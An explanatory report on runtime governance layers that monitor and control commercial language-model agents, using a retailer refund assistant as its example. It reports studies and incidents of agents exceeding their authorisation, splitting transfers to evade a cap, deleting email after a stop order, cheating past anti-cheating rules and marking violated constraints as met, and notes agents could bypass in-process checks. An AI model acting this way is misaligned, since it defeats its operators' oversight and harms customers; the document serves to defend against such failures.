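# Runtime Governance Layers for Commercial Language-Model APIs

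## What a governance layer is and what a hosted API lets it see

A runtime governance layer is software that sits between an application and a language model and checks what passes between them while the application runs. It keeps its own record of each conversation, tests every step against the operator's written rules, and can change, block or stop a step that breaks one. It also raises an alert when the system's behaviour moves away from an earlier baseline.

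Companies mostly build governance layers around models they do not own. They rent these models through a hosted API, sending text to the provider's machines and getting back text or a request to use a tool. They never receive the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Any control they want beyond the provider's own training has to come from outside the model, and it can only work with what the API exposes.

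### How an application uses a hosted model

An application communicates with a model through separate requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a format in which each request names a model and carries a list of messages from the user and the assistant, which is the model. A separate field holds the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions for the conversation. The response contains the next assistant message.

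By default the API is stateless, so the application has to resend the whole conversation with each request. At turn 12 of a support chat, the request contains the system prompt, the eleven earlier exchanges and the new question. OpenAI likewise describes its text-generation requests as independent and stateless. The application determines what history each request contains, and Anthropic points out that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves. A transcript inside a request is therefore weak evidence of what happened, so a layer whose rules depend on whether a customer passed an identity check should record the result when the check happens.

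Providers can also store the history for the customer. With OpenAI, the application can pass an identifier for the previous response or for a stored conversation. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and items in a stored conversation for longer. Anthropic has a beta feature called message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. In both cases, the application can send only the new content in later requests.

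Everything the model uses for one response has to fit in its context window, which providers measure in tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word). Current models have large windows. OpenAI lists 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic lists one million for Claude Opus 5. An ordinary support conversation will use far fewer.

A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, the application describes tools in its request, and the model can then ask to use one in a structured format in its response. The application runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model continues from there. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model requests a weather lookup, the application returns "20°C, sunny", and the model writes its answer. Below, a turn is one user message with the model's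 reply and any tool calls made in producing that reply. A session is the series of turns that the layer treats as one conversation.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a newer asynchronous mode in which the model keeps working while a tool runs. Even in this mode, the application executes the tool, so a refund remains a proposal until the customer's own systems carry it out. Most of a governance layer's enforcement power comes from the chance to intervene before that happens.

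### The running example

Take a retailer with a support assistant that looks up orders and issues refunds, in conversations of about 40 turns. The retailer has five rules:

1. The assistant confirms the customer's identity before it shows account data.
2. It never shows one customer's data to another.
3. Refunds above 200 euros in total need a human's approval.
4. The assistant says that it is an AI when a customer asks.
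5. Every complaint eventually gets an answer or a handover to a person.

A checker needs different information for each of these rules. It can test the fourth rule by reading a single exchange. It needs a running total to check the refund limit, because two refunds of 150 euros are each acceptable but together break the rule. No single turn shows that the complaint rule has been broken, because an answer might still come on the next turn.

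### What the layer can change

The layer can act on anything in the request or the response. Before sending a request, it can remove a card number from a customer's message, add an instruction, or withhold the refund tool until the customer has confirmed their identity. It can also cap the length of the response and, on many models, set the model's effort level. When the response arrives, the layer can replace a reply before the customer reads it, and it can refuse a tool call, correct its arguments or hold it for approval. It can end the session by sending no more requests.

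Some older controls no longer work. Temperature and top_p set how randomly a model chooses each token, and developers used to set temperature to zero to make behaviour more repeatable. OpenAI now tells developers to remove both settings from GPT-6 requests whenever the model reasons before answering, and developers cannot turn that reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 has dropped the same settings, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores them. Prefilling, in which developers wrote the opening words of a reply and the model had to continue from them, has mostly gone too. Anthropic returns an error for it on every model after the Claude 4.5 generation. Developers can still use structured outputs, which constrain a response to a fixed format.

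The newest restriction is on editing the earlier context of a conversation. Claude models return an encrypted record of their reasoning, called a thinking block, and the application sends it back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether each block arrives with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. The check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 when they use four other models. An application can drop the affected blocks, but the model then continues without that reasoning.

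A governance layer therefore has to redact a message before it first reaches the model, and redact it the same way on every resend. Deleting something from turn 6 at turn 20 will trigger the error. The layer can still add content at the end of the conversation. According to Anthropic, a system message placed partway through a conversation has the same authority as the original system prompt. A beta feature also lets the application remove a tool mid-session without changing earlier turns.

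### What stays hidden

Hosted APIs do not return activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it processes text. The retailer therefore cannot use safety methods that read or adjust those values, although the provider and people who run open-weight models can.

The model's reasoning is more attractive to monitor, because a layer that could read it might catch a bad plan before the model acted on it. No major provider returns it in full. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its recent models return an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary. On several of them, a request that tries to get the reasoning into the visible reply may be refused. OpenAI does not show reasoning tokens through the API and carries reasoning between calls in opaque items. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, describes an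 encrypted signature with an optional summary. Such summaries may help a developer work out why something went wrong, but they are poor evidence for a rule to act on because they are paraphrases and may be missing.

Providers are also withdrawing token probabilities. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a layer could use a near tie between "yes" and "no" to detect that the answer was close to a coin flip. An article that O'Reilly republished notes that Anthropic has never offered these figures, and gives distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's output, as a reason for providers to withhold them. Google's Gemini 3 models no longer return them, although the article lists Google as still returning the 20 most likely tokens. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6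 Flash)* whether their absence was a bug, and was told it was by design. LossFunctionary got a similar answer about Google's newer interface in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. OpenAI has developers remove the option from GPT-6 requests whenever reasoning is on, so models that can run without reasoning, such as GPT-6 Luna, may still return them.

A layer does get some useful metadata. Responses from Anthropic include the reason the model stopped and, for a refusal, the category of policy behind it. OpenAI and Google report how many tokens the model used for reasoning, so a layer can log that number even though it cannot read the reasoning itself.

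### Where the layer sits

The retailer could put its layer in the application as a library or on the network as a gateway, or it could leave the work to a service that the provider runs.

A library sees the most of the retailer's own data. It can read the login and payment systems directly, so it can check who the customer is and how much the retailer has already refunded, and it can block a refund immediately before the code that makes the payment. It misses any call that does not go through it, such as one from another team's script that uses the same API. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy also argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) that nobody can audit, update or enforce a check inside the agent's own process separately from the agent, and that an agent that can write code could in principle write code that bypasses the check. The first objection applies to the retailer, because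 a developer in a hurry can switch the check off. The second hardly applies, because the retailer's assistant has two tools and writes no code.

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) define the requirement more exactly by making the checker a separate object that the agent doing the work cannot write to. They accept that a check hosted in the agent's own runtime may be good engineering, but it cannot support their proof that no step counts as finished without an independent verdict. The retailer could come close to this by running the refund check as a separate service and having the payment system accept only refunds that service has approved.

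A gateway is a server through which every request to a model provider passes. LiteLLM, a tool for calling many providers' models through one interface, is available as both a gateway and a Python library. If only the gateway holds the provider's access key, no application can bypass it, and one set of rules covers every team. But the gateway can inspect only the traffic between the applications and the provider, and much of what the retailer cares about happens elsewhere. The gateway can remove the model's request for a refund before it reaches the application, but it can't observe the payment itself. It receives only the outcome that the application reports in its next request. It also can't identify the logged-in user unless the application sends that information.

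When the provider stores the conversation, a request may carry only a new message and an identifier, so a gateway that has lost its own records receives turn 23 without the earlier turns. Gateways also need updating when providers change their rules. Older versions of LiteLLM, for example, did not recognise the GPT-6 model names and passed on a temperature setting that OpenAI rejects.

The provider can see what the other two cannot. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews a model's reasoning as well as its actions, looking for cases where an agent has misread the user's instructions in a consequential matter such as moving sensitive data. It can stop a conversation. It works asynchronously, however, so the action may already be complete, and a stop does not undo it. Coverage depends on how the application calls the model:

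| How the application calls the model | What the monitoring does |
|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Monitors, and can block further execution |
| Responses API with none of these | Monitors and can send alerts, but does not stop the conversation automatically |
| Chat Completions API | Does not cover these requests |

An alert may come without a reason, and any reason it includes is only a category. OpenAI tells customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. The 200-euro limit is the retailer's rule, and only the retailer has the payment records needed to check it.

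For this assistant, the refund and identity checks belong next to the tools they protect. A gateway is worth adding if several teams share the API, and the provider's monitoring is a backup for catching problems that appear only in the model's reasoning.

### System prompts, content filters and dashboards

Many companies already have something that looks like governance, most commonly a line in the system prompt such as "never refund more than 200 euros without approval". Kaptein and colleagues describe the effect of such a line as statistical, meaning that it makes the bad action less likely but doesn't block it if the model attempts it anyway. Newer models follow instructions better. OpenAI reports this of GPT-6 Astra, and adds that the model can also be more sensitive to instructions in files it reads. An assistant that reads text from customers may therefore follow the company's rules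 more reliably, but also be more likely to follow instructions that a customer has planted in that text.

A content filter examines one message at a time. It can catch a card number or an insult, but it would pass both of the 150-euro refunds because neither message is a problem on its own. Kaptein and colleagues make the same point with a database read followed by an external email, a sequence that may leak data even though each step is harmless alone.

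They define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the next step breaks a rule. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the steps so far, so it can deny the assistant the refund tool but cannot allow the first refund and hold the second.

A logging dashboard keeps the sequence. OpenAI, for example, shows stored responses on its logs page. But a dashboard only displays what has happened, so the retailer would see the 300 euros only after paying them out. A governance layer keeps a similar record and checks it before the next action goes ahead.

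### Where the idea comes from

Programmers were checking running software against stated rules long before language models. In design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer developed with the Eiffel programming language in the 1980s, each routine has conditions that its caller must meet and conditions that it must meet in return, and each object has invariants that hold whenever other code can use it. Runtime verification, a research field since around 2000, attaches a monitor to a running program and compares the sequence of events with a formal specification. A theory of which rules a monitor can enforce developed alongside it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied these ideas to language-model agents. Among the systems that Kaptein and colleagues survey, MI9 checks an agent's behaviour against finite-state machines, AgentSpec is a small language for writing runtime constraints, and Agent Behavioral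 Contracts adds probabilistic guarantees and a bound on drift. Kaptein and colleagues' own framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured their checks and found 47 defective checks in code that had already shipped and passed review.

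## Deciding which failures the layer should catch

Current models handle most support cases, but none handles all. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on customer-service cases with written policies and scored their outcomes and tool calls. Gemini 3.8 scored highest, at 94 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86, GPT-6 Astra 83, and the weakest model 23.

Four kinds of failure appear only over a session, and they need different checkers:

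- **The model stops following a standing instruction**, such as the one to say that it is an AI. The layer can catch this by testing every reply against the instruction.
- **Permitted actions add up to a violation**, like the two 150-euro refunds. Ordinary code can catch this if it has a record of the earlier actions.
- **Risk builds across messages.** A customer might ask, over ten messages, which questions the identity check uses, whether a birthday is enough, and which addresses are on file. Someone has to read the messages together to notice. In an automatic system this usually means a model judge, a second language model that decides whether a conversation breaks a rule.
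- **The model loses a fact of the task**, and refunds the wrong one of a customer's two orders. Code can catch this if the layer recorded the right order number when the customer gave it.

### Instructions that fade

The first kind has the longest research history. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." They asked a test question in each of eight rounds and scored the answers with code. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to adopt the other copy's.

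That model is long out of date, but newer ones also drift from their prompts. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with ADHD through 14 exchanges. Model judges rated how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale up to 54. With no intervention, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full persona slowed the later decline by 35 to 38%, but nothing they tried stopped it. Following a refund policy takes much less acting, so the effect may well be smaller for the retailer.

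Rules about the form of an answer are a closer match. In Canaverde, Alves and colleagues' *SEQUOR* (2026), users set such rules and then kept asking questions for 50 turns. Across ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, accuracy fell between the first and last turns by an average of 26% with a single rule and 63% when users added more rules along the way. Gemini did best, but its accuracy still fell by 40% in the second case.

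*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable effect of conversation length between four and ten turns, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. Adding rules did reduce compliance, and with three rules most models kept only about a third of their single-rule pass rate. The conversations were shorter than SEQUOR's, and the earlier assistant replies were fixed in advance, so a model's own mistakes could not affect later turns. SEQUOR is probably the better guide to the effect of length on a 40-turn assistant. ComplexIF is a reason to keep the system prompt short, since extra rules reduce compliance even in short conversations.

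### DriftBench: restating a rule and obeying it

A model that breaks an old instruction may have lost track of it, or may still be able to recite it. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, built a benchmark called DriftBench to separate the two. It has 38 research briefs from 24 scientific fields, each with five to eight hard constraints and three to five forbidden moves. Seven models wrote research proposals from these briefs under four conditions:

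1. a single request
2. six turns in which the user only says "Continue."
3. six turns of pressure, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component"
4. the same pressure, with two extra turns that make the model go back over the brief

Kruthof scored 2,116 runs. A judge model rated each final proposal's adherence from 0 to 4, and any score below 4 meant the proposal had stretched or broken at least one hard constraint. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation. The last of these restatements were 97.3% accurate. The brief was still in the context window, so this shows that the models could find and repeat the constraints, but it does not test memory.

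The main measure is the "knows-but-violates" rate, the share of pressured runs in which the model restated the constraints correctly and its proposal still departed from one:

| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
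| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

GPT-5.4 scored adherence about half a point lower than Opus did on the same proposals, but scores from both judges fell by a similar amount under pressure. The average dropped from 3.77 to 3.45 under Opus and from 3.24 to 2.90 under GPT-5.4. Most lapses were mild. Opus gave 91% of the knows-but-violates runs a 3, meaning a stretched constraint. Human raters found outright violations in 7.7% of the single-request proposals they read and 36.6% of the pressured ones. I would trust the finding that pressure lowers adherence, but I would quote a rate only together with the judge that produced it.

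Rereading the brief helped some models. The rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and from 99% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although an output limit cut off many of Sonnet's proposals and probably hid part of its improvement. The rate barely changed for Llama or Flash-Lite and stayed at 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models' checklists were misleading as a safeguard. The prompts asked for a list of constraints with each final proposal. The commercial models' proposals departed from 229 constraints that were on their own lists. The models marked 223 of these as met and flagged none. A governance layer should never rely on a model's own report that it followed a rule.

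Kruthof does not claim that the result generalises. The conversations were short, and a customer asking for an exception applies a different kind of pressure from a scientist asking for novelty. But most of the drop in Flash-Lite happened at turn 2, so a layer that starts checking late in a session could miss it.

### Why instructions fade

The cause is not settled. The most common explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that one component of LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt. That share stayed level within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis, since they had only seen attention to the prompt and adherence to it decline together.

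*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) calculates how a prompt's share of attention shrinks as a conversation grows. If a model spread its attention evenly across tokens, a prompt of P tokens would receive P/(P + t) of it after t more tokens. A 1,000-token system prompt would get half the attention after 1,000 tokens of conversation, and about 5% after 20,000.

Xiang also measured how much a changed prompt still altered a model's internal state after t tokens of identical text. In trained models the difference shrank roughly as t^−α, with α between 0.55 and 0.7, so making the text ten times longer cut the difference to about a quarter. Adding attention to the prompt removed or reversed the decay, which is better evidence of a cause. However, the measurements come from small open models in the Pythia and Qwen families, and Xiang's proof isn't useful for texts as short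 as the ones measured.

Dilution also cannot be the full explanation if models can still recite the rules. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o reproduced earlier instructions perfectly in 61% of cases, and attributes the model's errors mostly to a failure to follow them. Attention maps in the same study show a model's attention concentrated on the latest instruction, so the newest request may outweigh the older rule. Kruthof leaves open both that explanation and a tendency to please the user.

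A model may also copy its own past behaviour. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the small model Qwen3.5-4B correctly sent two permitted email addresses to a cloud service and then sent a restricted one. When the first two questions were about room numbers instead, it refused to send the restricted address. Another explanation is that the model drifts away from its trained assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) traces this drift in the activations of three larger open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The models drifted most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding.

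The retailer cannot check which explanation fits without access to the model's internals, but it can test remedies. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often brings compliance back to 90–100%. Reminders are cheap enough to be worth sending, but the results from Leins and Kruthof are too mixed for the retailer to rely on reminders to enforce the refund limit.

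### Permitted steps that add up

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local violations, which are visible in the proposed action, from cumulative ones, which are visible only in its relation to earlier steps. In its example of a cumulative violation, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks to send it. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the violation is visible only when the request is checked against the earlier steps.

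In that example a planted instruction misleads the agent, but models also exceed their authorisation without an attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with both a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 57% of runs, most often by reading data it had no permission to use. The tasks were designed to tempt the models, so the rate in ordinary use may be far lower.

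*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) gives an example close to the retailer's. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger amounts. When asked to move $2,000, a model refused in plain chat but made two $1,000 transfers once it had a transfer tool. The experiments used only older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B.

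Human approvers can also miss these violations. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or reject an agent's actions. Those who saw only a short description of the next step approved 55% of the unsafe actions, while those who also saw the exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log approved 32.5%. Whoever approves the retailer's larger refunds therefore needs to see the session's refund total as well as the latest amount.

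Code with access to a good record does better. The same researchers' monitor caught 89% of 120 violating steps, and blocking the steps it flagged cut completed violations from 43% to 5% for one agent. Sometimes only the layer has the fact that decides whether an action breaks policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies cases in which that fact is missing from the model's context. For example, if a customer got a 150-euro refund by phone yesterday, the payment system has a record of it, but the assistant may not.

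### Risk that builds and facts that get lost

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

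OpenAI has since reported over 95% reliability in longer, harder conversations for an updated GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unclear. ChatGPT also now keeps short safety notes from earlier chats, because some risks only become visible across several chats. These are ChatGPT features, so a company using a model through the API may not get them.

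Evidence on lost facts is thinner. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on a second follow-up that depended on the earlier dialogue. The scoring may explain part of that gap, because the judge did not see the tool results from earlier tasks. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) describes a broader problem in complaint handling, where each reply is reasonable but the replies follow no coherent plan for resolving the complaint. This is far harder for a layer to catch than a wrong order number.

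### Choosing for the retailer

The retailer can start by listing harms as outcomes. "A customer receives 300 euros without approval" is better than "the model forgets the limit", because a check for the outcome works whatever the cause. The retailer's five rules supply most of the list, and published failures can fill gaps. One task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tempts the assistant to tell a customer that a refund request is with Finance when nobody has sent it there. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refund agent that noted it should not reveal a customer's internal flags and then listed them in its reply.

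The layer cannot catch a harm that nobody can see from outside the model. If a harm is visible and a yes-or-no rule captures it, code should check for it. If identifying the harm takes judgement, the layer needs a model judge or a person. The time available to catch the harm determines whether the check has to run before the action, before the customer sees the reply, or later.

| Harm | Visible from outside? | Yes-or-no rule? | When to stop it |
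|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds pass 200 euros in total without approval | Yes, in payment records | Yes | Before payment |
| Customer sees account data before the identity check | Yes, in the tool calls | Yes | Before the lookup |
| Assistant opens another customer's account | Yes, in the tool calls | Yes, if the layer knows who the customer is | Before the lookup |
| Reply reveals internal notes | Yes, in the reply | For exact copies; a paraphrase needs a judge | Before the customer sees it |
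| Reply reports a step that nobody took | Yes, against the layer's record | Partly: a judge finds the claim and code checks it | Before the customer sees it |
| Assistant denies being an AI | Yes, in the reply | Usually needs a judge | Before the customer sees it |
| Complaint gets no answer or handover | Yes, over the session | Yes, once the layer has logged the complaint and set a deadline | By the deadline |
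| Assistant steers customers towards store credit | The words are, the slant often isn't | No | Within weeks |

The retailer should leave the last failure out of the layer. Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund and asks whether to take store credit instead. The assistant describes both options truthfully but dwells on the advantages of credit. Each statement matches the retailer's records, and the customer makes the choice. A model judge could assess the answer, but no clear line separates a recommendation from a push, so it would probably interrupt many honest answers. The retailer can deal with this more slowly, by comparing models on such questions before choosing one and by having staff read a sample of transcripts each month. If staff find a problem, the retailer can offer refunds to the affected customers.

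## Keeping session state outside the conversation

Most of the checks in the retailer's table depend on facts from earlier turns: whether the customer passed the identity check, how much the retailer has already refunded and which complaints are still open. Keeping these facts in a separate record, the session state, is safer than searching the transcript for them at every turn. Ordinary code updates the record as things happen.

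The transcript is a poor record because it mixes facts with claims. A customer can type "your colleague already approved this", which then appears alongside the results of tool calls, and the model may mistake the claim for a fact. It may also repeat its own earlier mistake as fact. In a long conversation, software may replace older turns with a summary, which may omit an instruction that still applies.

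### How summaries lose instructions

Compaction means replacing older turns with a summary. Applications do it to stay within the context window, to save money, and to keep answers from getting worse, as they tend to when a conversation grows. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session.

In the best-known case, from February 2026, Meta's director of alignment, Summer Yue, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Yue says she added the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent then lost the instruction. It began deleting old email and continued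 after messages such as "Stop don't do anything". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue reported having to shut it down from the computer that hosted it.

Yue gave this explanation herself, and she was not sure it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she describes removing every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files and wonders whether she missed one. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later ones. A governance layer should itself enforce a "stop" instruction by refusing further tool calls.

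*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user only told it to continue, it deleted email without approval in 30 of them. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction and 28 of the 75 where the summary lost it, which is good evidence that the missing instruction caused most of the deletions. Restating the instruction after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions.

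Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, which mostly used open-weight models, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. In the 44 real coding sessions that Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints. The higher figure is probably closer to what a company using a leading model should expect, but the losses were uneven. Summaries dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

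Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each new summary starts from the last one. In Salle and colleagues' tests on long programming tasks, the first summary omitted about one of three anti-cheating rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules, and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.7. The agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so these tests don't show that losing a rule led to breaking it.

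In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that seven models never broke a rule while it was in view, but broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. The summaries were deliberately short, so ordinary rates may be lower. After compaction, the models broke company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, far more often than prohibitions that their training already supports. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek V4 Flash. A company that uses a cheaper model for summarising should therefore test that model separately.

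A rule's position made the largest difference. Many agent frameworks leave the system prompt out of compaction, and in Chen's tests a rule placed there lost none of its effect. When the same rule was in a user's message, violations rose by 50 points. The retailer's five written rules are therefore fairly safe in the system prompt. Facts that arise during the chat are more at risk, such as a manager's approval of one refund or a customer's request not to be phoned.

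A 40-turn support conversation rarely needs compaction. Anthropic's automatic version can't be set to trigger below 50,000 tokens, and the retailer can leave it off unless order lookups return very long results. If a conversation does need compaction, the retailer should choose when to run it, for example between two complaints, and never run it halfway through a refund. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an on-demand version that allows this, keeps recent turns word for word and accepts a custom prompt for the summary.

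Provider-side compaction also makes it harder to know what the model receives. OpenAI returns the summary as an encrypted item that customers are not meant to read, so the retailer could not check which instructions it kept. OpenAI's automatic compaction preserves tools that a developer added mid-conversation, but the application has to resend tools it defined in the request itself. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears old tool results before the prompt reaches the model. The retailer's copy of the transcript could then contain the result of an order lookup that the model no longer receives.

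### What the record contains

The retailer's state needs five main fields. It is a typed record, so each field accepts only certain kinds of value. For example, the identity status can be "confirmed" but not "probably confirmed".

| Field | Contents | What may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Customer number, status (unconfirmed, confirmed or failed), time of the check | The login system or the identity check |
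| Refunds | One entry per refund, with order, amount and status (pending, paid, failed or unknown) | The layer opens an entry and the payment system settles it |
| Approvals | Order, amount, approver, expiry time, whether already used | The system in which staff give approval; the layer marks it used |
| Complaints | Reference number, turn opened, deadline, status | A judge or staff member opens one; a handover record, or a separate judge's finding that a reply answered it, closes it |
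| Restriction level | Normal, no refunds, or staff only | Any check may raise it; only staff may lower it |

The layer calculates the refund total from the entries each time. When a session starts, it loads the customer's earlier refunds from the payment system, so the 150 euros somebody refunded by phone yesterday count towards the limit.

After each turn the layer applies an update rule:

S<sub>t</sub> = f(S<sub>t−1</sub>, R<sub>t</sub>, U<sub>t</sub>)

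S<sub>t−1</sub> is the state after the previous turn. R<sub>t</sub> is the set of verified tool results from the current turn, and U<sub>t</sub> is the text of the customer's message and the model's reply. A tool result is verified if the layer received it directly from the responsible system, such as the payment system, rather than from the conversation. The function f is ordinary code, so the same inputs always produce the same new state. If several results arrive in one turn, the layer applies the rule after each, because the next tool call may depend on the last one.

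The layer can grant permission based on verified results, but it can use text only as a reason to add precautions. If a customer writes "I've already confirmed who I am", the identity status does not change. If the customer writes "this is the third time I've complained", a model judge may open a complaint. The layer treats these claims differently because a mistaken complaint only gives the retailer an unnecessary follow-up, while a mistake about identity could expose somebody's account.

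The model's own text may therefore never confirm an identity, enter or settle a refund, create an approval, close a complaint or lower the restriction level. *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. Its model turns plain-language requests into database queries and charts. The model proposes each step, while the surrounding code holds the state and decides what runs. The model cannot approve its own request, alter the saved state or declare a run finished.

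In Wu and colleagues' system, each approval applies to one exact action. The code computes a fingerprint from the tool's name and its arguments, leaving out any field that could be mistaken for a confirmation. Changing the query or the date range changes the fingerprint and requires new approval. Each approval can be used only once, even if the action fails.

The retailer could handle its two refunds in the same way:

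1. At turn 9 the model asks to refund 150 euros for a jacket. The total would be 150, so the layer opens a pending entry and lets the call through. The payment system confirms it.
2. At turn 20 the model asks to refund 150 euros for a pair of boots. The total would be 300, so the layer holds the call and asks a member of staff.
3. The staff member approves 150 euros for the boots. The layer matches the approval to the held call, releases it and marks the approval as used.
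4. If the model now asks for 10 euros more, or for the boots again, the old approval does not apply.

Wu and colleagues' system behaved as specified in each of ten tests with deliberate faults, such as changed arguments and failed saves. It is a small prototype that only reads company data, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the design would handle payments.

When the retailer considers adding a field, it can use six questions from *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026): what the item may authorise, where it applies, whether it can change, where it came from, whether someone can undo its effects, and whether it is evidence or a command. For example, a request not to be phoned comes from the customer, applies to that customer in every session, and lasts until the customer withdraws it. It is an instruction to staff about how to make contact and authorises no payment,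 so the layer can safely accept it from the conversation.

### Retries, parallel calls and rewound conversations

A record kept by code can still be wrong. Suppose the retailer sends a 150-euro refund to the payment system and gets no answer, so it can't tell whether the money went out. If the layer tries again, the customer could receive 300 euros. The layer could also record the two attempts as separate refunds, which would make the total wrong if only one went through.

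The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique reference before the first attempt and send the same reference with every retry, so that the payment system treats a repeat as the same refund. Until the payment system answers, the layer marks the entry as unknown and counts it towards the limit. If the payment system cannot recognise repeated references, the layer should not retry. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' system repeats harmless lookups up to three times but never automatically repeats a database query that may already have run.

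Parallel calls can exceed the limit even when nothing malfunctions. A model may request two refunds in one response, or a customer may have two chats open. If each refund is for 120 euros and both checks read a total of zero before either refund is recorded, both will pass and the retailer will pay out 240 euros. To prevent this, the layer locks the customer's refund record, checks the total, adds the pending entry and then releases the lock. The lock has to cover the customer and not just the session, because two chats would otherwise have separate locks.

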